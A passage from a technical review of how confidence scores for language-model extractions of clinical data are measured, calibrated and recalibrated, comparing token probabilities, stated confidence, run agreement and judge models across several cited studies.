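| ECE, all extractions | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| ECE, definitely absent findings | 0.115 | 0.048 |
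| ECE, uncertain findings | 0.528 | 0.407 |
| Share of uncertain findings that were correct | 30.5% | 44.4% |

"Pneumonia: possible" in the X-ray example would be an uncertain finding. Fewer than half of Llama's uncertain findings were correct, although the model had assigned them high probabilities. Its overall figure of 0.085 looks respectable on its own and doesn't reveal this problem. The figures for the rarer categories are approximate because there were only 100 reports, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

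The same researchers ran GPT-4.1 on 1,000 drug labels, where its confidence scores were generally too low instead of too high. ECE ranged from 0.022 for adverse reactions, the largest section, to 0.211 for use in children. GPT-5-mini graded these extractions, so some of the apparent miscalibration may come from grading errors.

One remedy is to average the ECEs of all fields with equal weight, so that large fields don't dominate the result. A separate ECE for each important field is more useful to a hospital, which may care far more about drug doses than visit dates. Fifteen labelled examples of a field are too few for a meaningful ECE, so evaluators have to label extra examples of rare fields.

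### An extractor that became underconfident

Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) trained an extractor to be less confident when it was wrong in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*. The extractor became much more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) more than doubled. Their "two-phase" framework has two phases of training, not an extractor followed by a second model that scores its output.

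The data were notes that medical students wrote for the clinical skills part of the United States licensing examination. The notes cover ten set cases, each with a fixed list of features that a good note should mention. Experts had marked where each feature appeared. Hospital records are less uniform and have no such list, so the results may not apply to them.

In phase one, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral Nemo, an open model, on notes paired with the correct extractions. In phase two, the model extracted features itself, and a program computed a confidence score for each from the average of its token probabilities, adjusted for length and with a little random noise added. The program then compared the features with the experts' annotations. An extracted feature that matched no annotation counted as a hallucination, and an annotation that matched no extracted feature counted as a miss.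 The model received a penalty for poor extractions if its confidence was above a threshold, which rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. The penalty grew with the confidence. Misses carried more weight than hallucinations (0.5 against 0.2) because the model was leaving out too much after phase one.

On 1,839 unseen notes, the original model, prompted with a few examples, hallucinated 3,081 features and missed 6,376. After both phases of training on 700 notes, it hallucinated 311 and missed 708. Most of the improvement came from phase one, which alone, with only 100 training notes, reduced hallucinated features to 465 and missed features to 957. Phase two then raised the 100-note model's F1 from 0.952 to 0.973 when the researchers matched features by meaning.

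They measured calibration during phase two of the 100-note run, over five epochs (passes through the training data):

| | First epoch | Fifth epoch |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.819 | 0.986 |
| Mean confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| Brier score | 0.087 | 0.036 |

The model's extractions improved during training, but its confidence stayed about the same. By the end, the gap between F1 and mean confidence was 0.146, which accounts for practically all of the ECE. The reliability diagrams also show this shift, with scores between 0.9 and 1.0 slightly too high in the first epoch and too low in the fifth. This is probably because training penalized high confidence in wrong answers but had no matching penalty for low confidence in correct ones. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have been too restrictive.

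Higher accuracy by itself would have lowered the Brier score, though they read the drop as a sign of better probabilistic predictions. If every extraction were correct and every score were 0.84, the Brier score would be 0.16², or about 0.026, and the ECE would be 0.16, which are both close to the final figures.

The numbers are also hard to compare with those from other studies, because for this test Abumelha and colleagues scored each feature on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 by how much the extracted text overlapped with the annotation, rather than marking it right or wrong. They did not measure AUROC, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors tended to have lower confidence scores. They argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in medicine, but it sends more correct extractions to human reviewers, who have limited time.

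### When the share of correct extractions changes

A validator's scores can lose their calibration in a new setting even if it recognises errors as well as before. Suppose a validator accepts 95% of right extractions and 30% of wrong ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 extractions from an accurate extractor and 1,000 from a weaker one:

| | 90% of extractions right | 60% of extractions right |
|---|---|---|
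| Right extractions accepted | 855 of 900 | 570 of 600 |
| Wrong extractions accepted | 30 of 100 | 120 of 400 |
| Share of accepted extractions that are right | 96.6% | 82.6% |

When the share of correct extractions before acceptance falls from 90% to 60%, the share of errors among accepted extractions rises from about 1 in 30 to more than 1 in 6. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an extraction is right by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, whatever the odds were before. Odds of 9 to 1 therefore become 28.5 to 1, while odds of 1.5 to 1 become only 4.75 to 1.

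Numerical scores shift in the same way. Suppose a validator's scores are calibrated on data where 90% of extractions are right, and the hospital then uses it on data where 60% are right. The starting odds have fallen by a factor of six, so the odds for every score should also be divided by six. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 3.2 to 1, so the adjusted score should be 0.76.

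The share of correct extractions differs between fields. About 83% of GPT-4.1's definite findings in the chest X-ray reports were correct, against 30.5% of its uncertain ones. The share may also differ between hospitals, if one dictates its reports and another uses templates, and it can change from year to year when coding rules change or a developer replaces the extractor. If the new extractor is better, the old scores will be too low, as they were for Abumelha and colleagues.

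AUROC would be the same in both columns of the table if right and wrong extractions each kept the same score distribution. This is why discrimination often holds up better than calibration in a new setting, although new kinds of error may still weaken it. Xia and colleagues tested about a dozen scoring methods on Llama 3.1 8B with general-knowledge, science and mathematics questions. Asking the model to state its confidence in a second turn ranked answers best on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but was among the worst methods on TriviaQA, which has free-form answers. A hospital that adopts a validator from elsewhere therefore has reason to check both discrimination and calibration on its own labelled extractions.

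### Recalibration

Developers can often correct poor calibration without retraining a model. They use a set of labelled extractions to fit a rule that converts the validator's scores to new ones, then apply the rule to all later scores. The labelled set has to be separate from the data that trained the model, and it should resemble the extractions to come. Three methods for fitting the rule are common.

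**Temperature scaling** adjusts all scores by dividing a model's logits (the raw values from which it computes probabilities) by a single number, the temperature T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a developer who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the X-ray example, the extractor gave "present" 0.58 and "possible" 0.37. Suppose "absent" had 0.03 and "not mentioned" 0.02. With T = 2, the four become 0.45, 0.36, 0.10 and 0.08. The model's incorrect answer, "present", does not change.

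To choose T, a program searches for the value that makes the correct labels most probable. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for one image classifier and from 8.02% to 4.11% for a classifier of newsgroup posts. On the Reuters articles, where ECE was already low, it rose slightly from 0.85% to 0.91%.

The method fits only one number, so it can work on a small labelled set, but the set must contain errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model's top answer is right in every labelled case, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into complete certainty. This is a real danger with accurate extractors, because at 99.65% accuracy a random sample of 200 extractions has about an even chance of containing no errors. Their simplest safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

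**Platt scaling** adds a second number. It takes the log-odds z of the old score and computes

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and the offset b moves them all up or down. For yes/no predictions, temperature scaling is the special case with b set to zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The offset matters when the share of correct extractions has changed. Dividing all odds by six, as in the example above, subtracts about 1.8 from every log-odds value. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5.

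Platt's original method also guards against overfitting small samples by fitting the curve to targets slightly less extreme than 1 and 0. With 190 correct extractions and 10 incorrect ones, the targets are 0.995 and 0.083.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. A program sorts the labelled extractions by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group is more accurate than the one above it. Each group's accuracy then becomes its new score. Suppose five extractions with scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the program merges them, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it can also fit chance variation in the data. In this example, it treats any extraction scoring 0.90 or above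 as certain to be right, based on only two cases.

*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight prediction problems, with labelled sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Both improved the scores, and Platt scaling did better below about 2,000 cases. That threshold could be different for language models, because the study used boosted decision trees, whose scores are distorted in the S-shape that Platt scaling corrects. In *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a study of rare image categories, isotonic regression did better with only tens of labels. The number of errors in the labelled set probably matters more than its total size. At 99.65% accuracy, 2,000 labelled extractions contain about seven errors, which provide very little evidence of what a low score should mean.

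There is good evidence that recalibration works on biomedical text. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025) covered nine language models and 13 datasets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 23.9% to 46.6% depending on the task. After isotonic regression or histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, the best averages were between 0.1% and 4.1%. These figures do not measure discrimination, since a constant score equal to the average accuracy would also have an ECE near zero.

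Recalibrating with a single rising curve cannot improve the order of the scores. If a wrong extraction has a score of 0.97 and a correct one 0.90, the wrong one will still score at least as high afterwards. AUROC stays the same, apart from small changes when isotonic regression creates ties. Temperature scaling applied to several options at once preserves their order within an extraction but can change the order between extractions. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.58 against a single rival at 0.42 initially ranks above an answer with 0.55 against three rivals at 0.15 each, but at T = 0.5 their probabilities become 0.66 and 0.82, respectively.

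Better ranking generally requires new information, and sometimes the name of the field is enough. Abumelha and colleagues rejected recalibration partly because the same words, such as "fever", can be a correct extraction in one examination case and a wrong one in another, so a single correction for all cases would be inappropriate. Developers can instead fit a separate correction for each case or field. For the constant validator, which scores every fact 0.95, separate corrections would change the score to 0.97 in the common field and 0.77 in the rare one, raising AUROC from 0.5 to 0.69. Fitting a correction for each field requires a labelled set for every field, including the rare ones.

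## Scores taken from the extracting model

The easiest confidence scores to obtain come from the extractor itself, since they require no second model. The extractor computes token probabilities as it writes, it can write a confidence figure next to each value, and a developer can run it several times on the same document to see whether the answer changes. But these signals describe the extractor's output, and may be only weakly related to whether an extraction is correct.

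### Token probabilities

Most extracted values are several tokens long, so a program has to combine their probabilities into one score. A common choice is the geometric mean, which *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* computes as

score = exp((1/k) × Σ ln p_i)

An extracted value can be scored by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, (p_1 × … × p_k)^(1/k), where k is the number of tokens in the value and p_i is the probability of token i given the document and the preceding output. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Unlike a plain product, this score does not shrink just because a value is long. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so the two measures rank extractions identically, with lower perplexity meaning higher confidence.

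Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about an important token. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first, "Ant", but once that was in place, the later tokens had very high probabilities. The average was 0.754. With invented probabilities of 0.10 for the first token and 0.99 for each of the other four, the geometric mean is 0.63, although the probability of the whole phrase is less than 0.10. A developer can use the lowest token probability as the score instead, but then one unusual abbreviation can give a correct value a low score.

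Token probabilities also depend on wording. If an extractor gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.50 and "myocardial infarction" 0.45, either answer scores only about 0.5, although the phrases mean the same thing and together hold 95% of the probability. Scores can also be too high. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a study of data extraction from invoices, Kumar (2026) points out that a model transcribing garbled text from a bad scan can give every token a high probability because it is copying the text accurately.

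Two other measures take account of the answers that the model did not choose. The margin is the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all of them:

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With four options it can reach ln 4, or about 1.39. The first row below is the pneumonia field from the X-ray example, and the second is an invented alternative:

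| Present | Possible | Absent | Not mentioned | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 1.14 |

The token probability of "present" is the same in both rows. The margin indicates more doubt in the first row, because "possible" is a close second, while entropy indicates more doubt in the second row, because the remaining probability is more spread out. The margin suits a field where errors usually come from confusing two neighbouring categories, but it ignores all candidates below the top two. Both measures are also sensitive to wording. If the model split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the margin would be small and the entropy high, even though the fact was not in doubt.

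Developers can compute these scores only if the model's interface returns token probabilities. In *MADE*, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) obtained them from GPT-4.1 but not from GPT-5. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service as interfaces that do not return them. This is too broad for OpenAI, because Kumar also obtained them from GPT-4o. Developers therefore have to check each model. Some interfaces return only the top few alternatives for each token (Kumar requested five), so developers can only approximate the entropy. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can access all the probabilities.

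### Stated confidence

A program can prompt any model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and divide the result by 100. But the model generates this number as text, one token at a time, and it produces some numbers far more often than others.

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured this on four classification tasks outside medicine. On film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence scores and gave more than half of its answers exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same clustering. Such clustering leaves few usable acceptance thresholds. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy would have to send about another sixth of the answers to a reviewer because the first threshold fell 0.1 percentage points short.

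Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. Instead of taking "95" at face value, a program averages over the digits that the model could have written:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a score of 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. On the film reviews, the method reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. Average AUROC over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the method allows finer thresholds but hardly improves ranking. It also requires token probabilities, and developers often use stated confidence because they don't have them.

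*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on questions that patients might ask about their scans. The study used 2,000 questions generated from 200 American radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered every question twice, with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers. Radiologists agreed with 90.5% of the 1,200 grades they checked.

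The correlation between stated confidence and the grade was at most r = 0.124, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The confidence score was 10 on 69.2% of Grok's answers, 9 on 84.0% of GPT-4o mini's and 9 on 70.9% of Claude's. Scores that vary so little are bound to correlate weakly with the grade, but GPT-4o mini's high-confidence answers were also no better than its answers overall. Among those with a confidence of 8 or more, 16.1% were inadequate, the same as its overall rate. Of the 146 answers from all three models with clinically significant errors, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence of at least 8.

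Claude's low scores were somewhat informative. The published rates imply that only about 3% of its answers scored below 8, but 10 of its 26 most serious errors did. A reviewer could reasonably treat a low score from such a model as a warning, though a high score is little reassurance.

Newer models seem better calibrated, at least on examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, the model gave a confidence figure in response to a second prompt. The average ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for the older GPT-4o.

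These results don't establish that the confidence scores could be used to identify wrong answers, because the study did not report AUROC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88.6% of the time, and its accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. If it had stated 88.6% for every question, its average ECE would have been below 0.05, lower than that of any model in the study, even though a constant score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

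### Agreement across repeated runs

A developer can also run the extractor several times on the same document, with each token drawn at random according to its probability. The simplest score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If ten runs on the X-ray report produce "present" six times and "possible" four times, "present" scores 0.6.

When a field has a one-token answer and the model doesn't reason beforehand, running the extractor repeatedly only estimates the token probability, and takes more compute than reading it from a single run. The extractor gave "present" a probability of 0.58, so ten runs should produce it about six times, give or take one or two. Repeated runs add more information when the model reasons before answering, because its reasoning can differ between runs, or when it can phrase the same fact in several ways.

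Different phrasings create a problem of their own, since a program that compares text treats them as disagreement. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring the spread. The basic entropy formula is the one above, with p now standing for the share of runs that gave each distinct answer, as Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, define it. Suppose ten runs give "myocardial infarction" five times, "heart attack" four times and "angina" once:

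| | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| By wording | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| By meaning | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |

Grouping shows that nine of the ten runs agree. Some versions weight each answer by its token probabilities instead of counting runs.

Kumar argues that semantic entropy does not directly suit structured extraction, where a value must match the reference almost exactly. This holds for an invoice number or a field with four permitted values. A free-text field that evaluators judge by meaning is closer to the problem the method was designed for. Even there, the grouping step has to be strict, because treating "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" as equivalent removes the disagreement a reviewer needs to see.

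A model can also make the same mistake every time. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a patient reports only a fever, which could mean influenza, a cold or pneumonia. The model repeatedly answers "flu" because flu is common in its training data, so the agreement score is high even though the evidence is weak. An extractor that always reads "cannot be excluded" as "present" would fail in the same way. Varying the prompt between runs may expose some of these errors. Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this for cancer reports, so that a relation found with four of five prompts scores 0.80. They had no expert labels, so they could not test whether these scores were calibrated.

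Results for agreement vary widely between tasks. Nan and colleagues found it better than the alternatives on school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. For Llama 3 8B on the mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.891 for agreement, 0.694 for perplexity and 0.636 for stated confidence. On Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification tasks, agreement over four runs of Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of only 0.573, the lowest of the methods compared. This is partly because four runs can produce only a few different scores. The type of error probably matters too. A model that slips in a long calculation seldom gets the same wrong number twice, but one that misjudges a category may do so every time. Extraction into fixed categories looks more like the second case.

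### MADE: coding reports about medical devices

Agarwal and colleagues compared these signals on a medical task with more than 20 models. Their benchmark, MADE, uses reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes these reports with codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. There are 1,154 codes in a three-level hierarchy, and a report has about nine on average. The training reports date from 2015 to 2023. The 10,288 test reports date from July 2024 to June 2025, a period chosen to reduce the chance that a model had already seen them.

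The researchers tested four kinds of model. Two kinds were trained on the reports: classifiers, which give a probability for every code, and models that write the codes out as text. The other two kinds were general models that received ten similar reports with their codes in the prompt. Some of these answered directly, while reasoning models worked through the problem in writing first.

To test a score, a program removes the reports with the most uncertain predictions first and tracks the quality of the rest. Quality is the Jaccard score, the number of codes that the prediction and the reference share divided by the number that appear in either. Plotting average quality against the share of reports removed gives a curve, and the area under it goes into the prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

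PRR = (area for the score − area for random removal) / (area for ideal removal − area for random removal)

Ideal removal always discards the worst remaining prediction. If the areas are 0.62 for the score, 0.50 for random removal and 0.70 for ideal removal, PRR is (0.62 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50) = 0.6. A score that does no better than random removal has a PRR of about 0, and one that matches ideal removal has a PRR of 1.

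| | Median macro-F1 | Median PRR | Range of PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.38–0.52 |
| Trained to write codes | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Prompted, direct answer | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.05–0.34 |

The figures for models that write codes are slightly inflated, because each uses whichever token-probability measure worked best for that model. Reasoning models still did poorly. GPT-5 tied for the highest macro-F1, at 0.54, but has no PRR because its interface did not provide token probabilities.

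The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison, since each size came in a direct and a reasoning version:

| | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, reasoning | PRR, direct | PRR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The reasoning versions assigned codes more accurately, but their token probabilities were much worse at identifying bad predictions. Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open. A likely explanation is that a reasoning model settles on its codes while it reasons. If the reasoning ends with "so the code is A0405", the model will give that code a probability near 1 when it writes the final answer, even if the earlier steps were doubtful.

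The researchers compared all the signal types for two of the models that answer directly. They measured agreement as the similarity between the sets of codes from five runs.

| PRR | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Agreement | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Entropy and agreement combined | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stated confidence and agreement combined | 0.36 | 0.28 |

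Stated confidence was no better than chance, and combining it with agreement gave worse results than agreement alone. Entropy did slightly better than agreement and needed one run instead of five. Stated confidence was tested on only these two models, which gave the codes and the confidence figure in a single answer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking for the figure in a separate prompt might work better.

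They also describe every type of model as markedly underconfident, but their measure cannot establish this for models that write codes, because it does not separate omissions from low confidence. It averages the probabilities given to a report's correct codes and counts any code the model left out as zero. Kimi K2 had the worst result (0.97, where 0 is ideal), but its Jaccard score was only 0.07, so it had missed nearly all the correct codes.

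Assigning codes is close to extraction, but a coder has to decide which category an event belongs to, and the report may contain no phrase to copy. PRR also ranks whole reports, whereas a hospital needs to rank single facts. Missed codes lower a report's Jaccard score, so a signal's PRR improves if it identifies reports with omissions, which a score attached to one extraction cannot do. The reference codes also have weaknesses, since single annotators seem to have assigned them, some of the labels originally came from manufacturers, and nobody has measured how well annotators agree.

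### Twenty-seven methods in medical consultation

On a different medical task, Ren and colleagues obtained much better results for stated confidence. They compared 27 methods, of which 10 were based on token probabilities, 13 on agreement and 4 on the model's assessment of itself. The models diagnosed patients in 583 cases from three datasets: DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (dialogues between doctors and patients) and MedQA (licensing-examination questions with the answer options removed). They revealed each case to the models in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full information. Ren and colleagues ran all 27 methods on Llama 3.1 and the 11 that need only the model's text on GPT-4.1.

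Plain stated confidence followed accuracy closely as information accumulated, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama and 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. For most other methods, the correlation varied widely between datasets. For example, Llama's perplexity had a correlation of 0.978 on MedQA but 0.508 on DDXPlus.

These correlations are high partly because each one compares just six pairs of averages, one for each stage. If mean confidence rises from 60 to 90 while accuracy rises from 20% to 70%, the correlation can be close to 1 even if right and wrong answers have identical scores within every stage. On MedQA, stated confidence had correlations of 0.972 and 0.989, yet the self-assessment methods were poor at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones, and agreement did best. On the other two datasets, self-assessment had the higher AUROC. Entropy's AUROC for Llama also varied by dataset.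 It was 0.766 on MedQA but only 0.501 on DDXPlus.

The researchers conclude that a medical confidence score should also reflect whether the patient has provided enough information. Their own method, MedConf, therefore compares the patient's symptoms with those expected for the diagnosis. This makes sense for diagnosis but could mislead an extraction validator. If a note contains "appendicitis confirmed at surgery" but no symptoms, the extraction "appendicitis: present" is correct and should score highly.

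### Tests on extraction itself

The weaknesses of these signals come from how language models produce text, so they should affect extraction too. The ranking of the methods is much less likely to carry over. To answer an exam question or make a diagnosis, the model has to supply knowledge that the prompt lacks. In extraction, the prompt usually contains the answer, and errors come from misreading a phrase, choosing the wrong field or misapplying a convention.

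The few direct tests are kinder to stated confidence than MADE or the radiology questions were. In the San Diego study of coronary CT reports, it was only slightly worse than perplexity at finding misread arteries. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, compared three signals on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices:

| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
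| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |

The test set had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.06 and the ranking of the three signals could easily change. At a threshold of 0.5, all three accepted nearly every field, right or wrong.

A simple average seems to waste much of the information in token probabilities. Kumar also trained a classifier on several statistics of the probabilities and entropies, such as their minimum and spread. It reached an AUROC of 0.880 but required 1,072 labelled fields. A classifier that used only the text-recognition software's reading of the scanned page did about as well (0.896), because many of the errors began with a poor scan. Notes typed directly into a hospital's system would lack that signal.

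Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues (2025) developed CeRTS, a token-probability score for clinical extraction. Earlier scores used only the probabilities along the one answer the model wrote. CeRTS uses the fixed structure of JSON output to search for all the likely answers and takes account of the probability of each. In the X-ray example, it would use the 0.37 for "possible" as well as the 0.58 for "present". When a value has several tokens, CeRTS follows the alternatives through to complete answers, which the margin and entropy of single tokens do not.

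The researchers tested CeRTS on lung cancer discharge summaries with eight open models. CeRTS discriminated better than the previous leading estimator on every model and was better calibrated on most. Confidence and accuracy matched best for Qwen 2.5. The method performed poorly with DeepSeek-R1, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. DeepSeek-R1 also had a low PRR in MADE, at 0.24.

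Agreement across runs might suit reasoning models better, because each run repeats the reasoning as well as the answer. The results on school mathematics suggest this, but Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement only for models that answer directly. A hospital using a reasoning model as its extractor would have to test this on its own labelled documents and pay for several full runs on each.

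## Scores from a second model that checks the first

A judge model scores an extraction by reading it alongside the source text. It needs no token probabilities from the extractor and no repeated extraction runs, so a hospital can add one to any extractor, including a reasoning model whose token probabilities are uninformative. The judge adds at least one more reading of every document, and its score can be no more accurate than that reading.

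### What the judge model reads and scores

A judge model's prompt contains the source document, the extraction and a question such as "How certain are you that this value is correct, from 0 to 100?" It should also contain the extractor's instructions and schema. In the X-ray example, a judge that receives only the report and "pneumonia: present" might approve the entry, because the report does discuss pneumonia. If the prompt also lists the four permitted values, the judge is more likely to detect that "possible" fits better. Similarly, a local convention in the San Diego study counted "mild to moderate" narrowing as 25–49%, and a judge without that rule might assign the phrase to a different range.

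Developers can ask for one score for the whole output, a score for every field in a single call, or a score for each field in its own call. For an invented note of 3,000 tokens and a form with 50 fields, the amount of source text to process differs widely:

| Design | Calls | Source text processed | Scores produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 1 | 3,000 tokens | 1 |
| All fields in one call | 1 | 3,000 tokens | 50 |
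| One call per field | 50 | 150,000 tokens | 50 |

Goh and Mueller found that scoring each field in a separate call consistently ranked errors better than scoring all the fields in one call. They attribute this to a model's limited capacity to process information in one call. A model checking 50 fields has to divide that capacity among them, whereas a model checking a single field can apply it all to the relevant passage and rule. They also found that a judge scoring the output as a whole tended to overlook mistakes in some fields. Scoring each field within one call caught some of these mistakes because the judge had to write something about every field.

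Separate calls are slower and more expensive, although many providers charge less for text repeated between calls. They can also exceed a provider's limits. One company told Goh and Mueller that it hit these limits when it tried this method on financial documents with more than 50 fields.

A clinical system with few fields can check each one in a separate call. *VERGE* (2026) describes one that looks for seven findings related to early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes. A program turns the extractor's output into seven records, each with the finding, the extracted value and the supporting evidence. It passes them one at a time to a validator, along with the full note. The validator first measures how closely the evidence matches the note's wording, then has a judge model assess whether the claim is clinically valid. Before it accepts that a finding is absent, it searches the note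 for words that might indicate the opposite, which can reveal findings the extractor missed. The validator returns a label, either "verified" or "refine", rather than a graded score.

### How CONSTRUCT combines five calls

Goh and Mueller's own tool, CONSTRUCT, is a compromise between the cheap and expensive designs. It always makes five calls to the judge model, however many fields there are. Each call gives the judge the extractor's full prompt, the schema and the output, with different instructions. The calls run in parallel, and the program ignores any that take too long.

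The five calls use three kinds of prompt. One asks about the whole output, two ask for a score for every field, and two ask for a list of suspect fields followed by a score for the whole output. The last column shows how much AUROC fell, in relative terms, when Goh and Mueller removed that call:

| Call | What the judge model has to do | Form of the answer | Loss of AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
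| 1 | Argue that the output might be wrong, then rate the whole output | 0–100 | 4.4% |
| 2 | Rate each field, giving at most 50 if the value can't be verified | 0–100 per field | 3.2% |
| 3 | Rate each field in words, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect" | five steps per field | 3.6% |
| 4 | List every field with even a small inaccuracy, then rate the whole output | list and 0–100 | 3.8% |
| 5 | Describe the evidence for each field and its weaknesses, then list suspect fields and rate the whole output | list and 0–10 | 5.7% |

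The program converts all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. In call 3, for example, "Certain" becomes 1, "Mostly Certain" 0.75 and "Likely Incorrect" 0. In calls 4 and 5, a listed field receives 0.1 and every other field 0.9. Goh and Mueller tried token probabilities instead of these two fixed numbers but found the probabilities overconfident and noisy.

A field's final score is the plain average of its scores from calls 2 to 5. In one example from a test on personal data, the text describes a seminar that has moved "NE Northeast". GPT-4.1-mini extracted "NE Northeast", but the reference value is "Northeast". The field scored 0.75, which is the average if one call lists the field as suspect and the other three find nothing wrong ((1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4). In the same output, the model extracted "sex" from "sex education seminar" as a person's sex, and that field scored 0.05.

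The score for the whole output is also an average of several numbers. Calls 1, 4 and 5 supply one each. Calls 2 and 3 supply only field scores, so the program first combines each call's field scores with a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = n / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_n)

Here n is the number of fields and s_i is the score of field i. Goh and Mueller illustrate CONSTRUCT with an invoice whose four fields score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. If these had all come from one call, the harmonic mean would be

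4 / (1.01 + 33.33 + 6.25 + 1.02) = 0.10

An output with even one wrong field is wrong as a whole, and the field scored 0.03 is a date that does not exist, 31 February. The ordinary mean is still 0.54, which makes the invoice look about as likely to be right as wrong. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest scores, so it acts as a soft minimum. A true minimum (0.03) would not reflect the second suspect field.

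A single low score lowers the harmonic mean less as the number of fields grows. With one field at 0.1 and three at 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.30. With one at 0.1 and 55 at 0.95, it is 0.82, even though the output is no less likely to contain an error. The harmonic mean also differs from the probability that every field is right. If 56 fields each had a 95% chance of being right and erred independently, all 56 would be right only about 6% of the time, but the harmonic mean of those probabilities would be 0.95.

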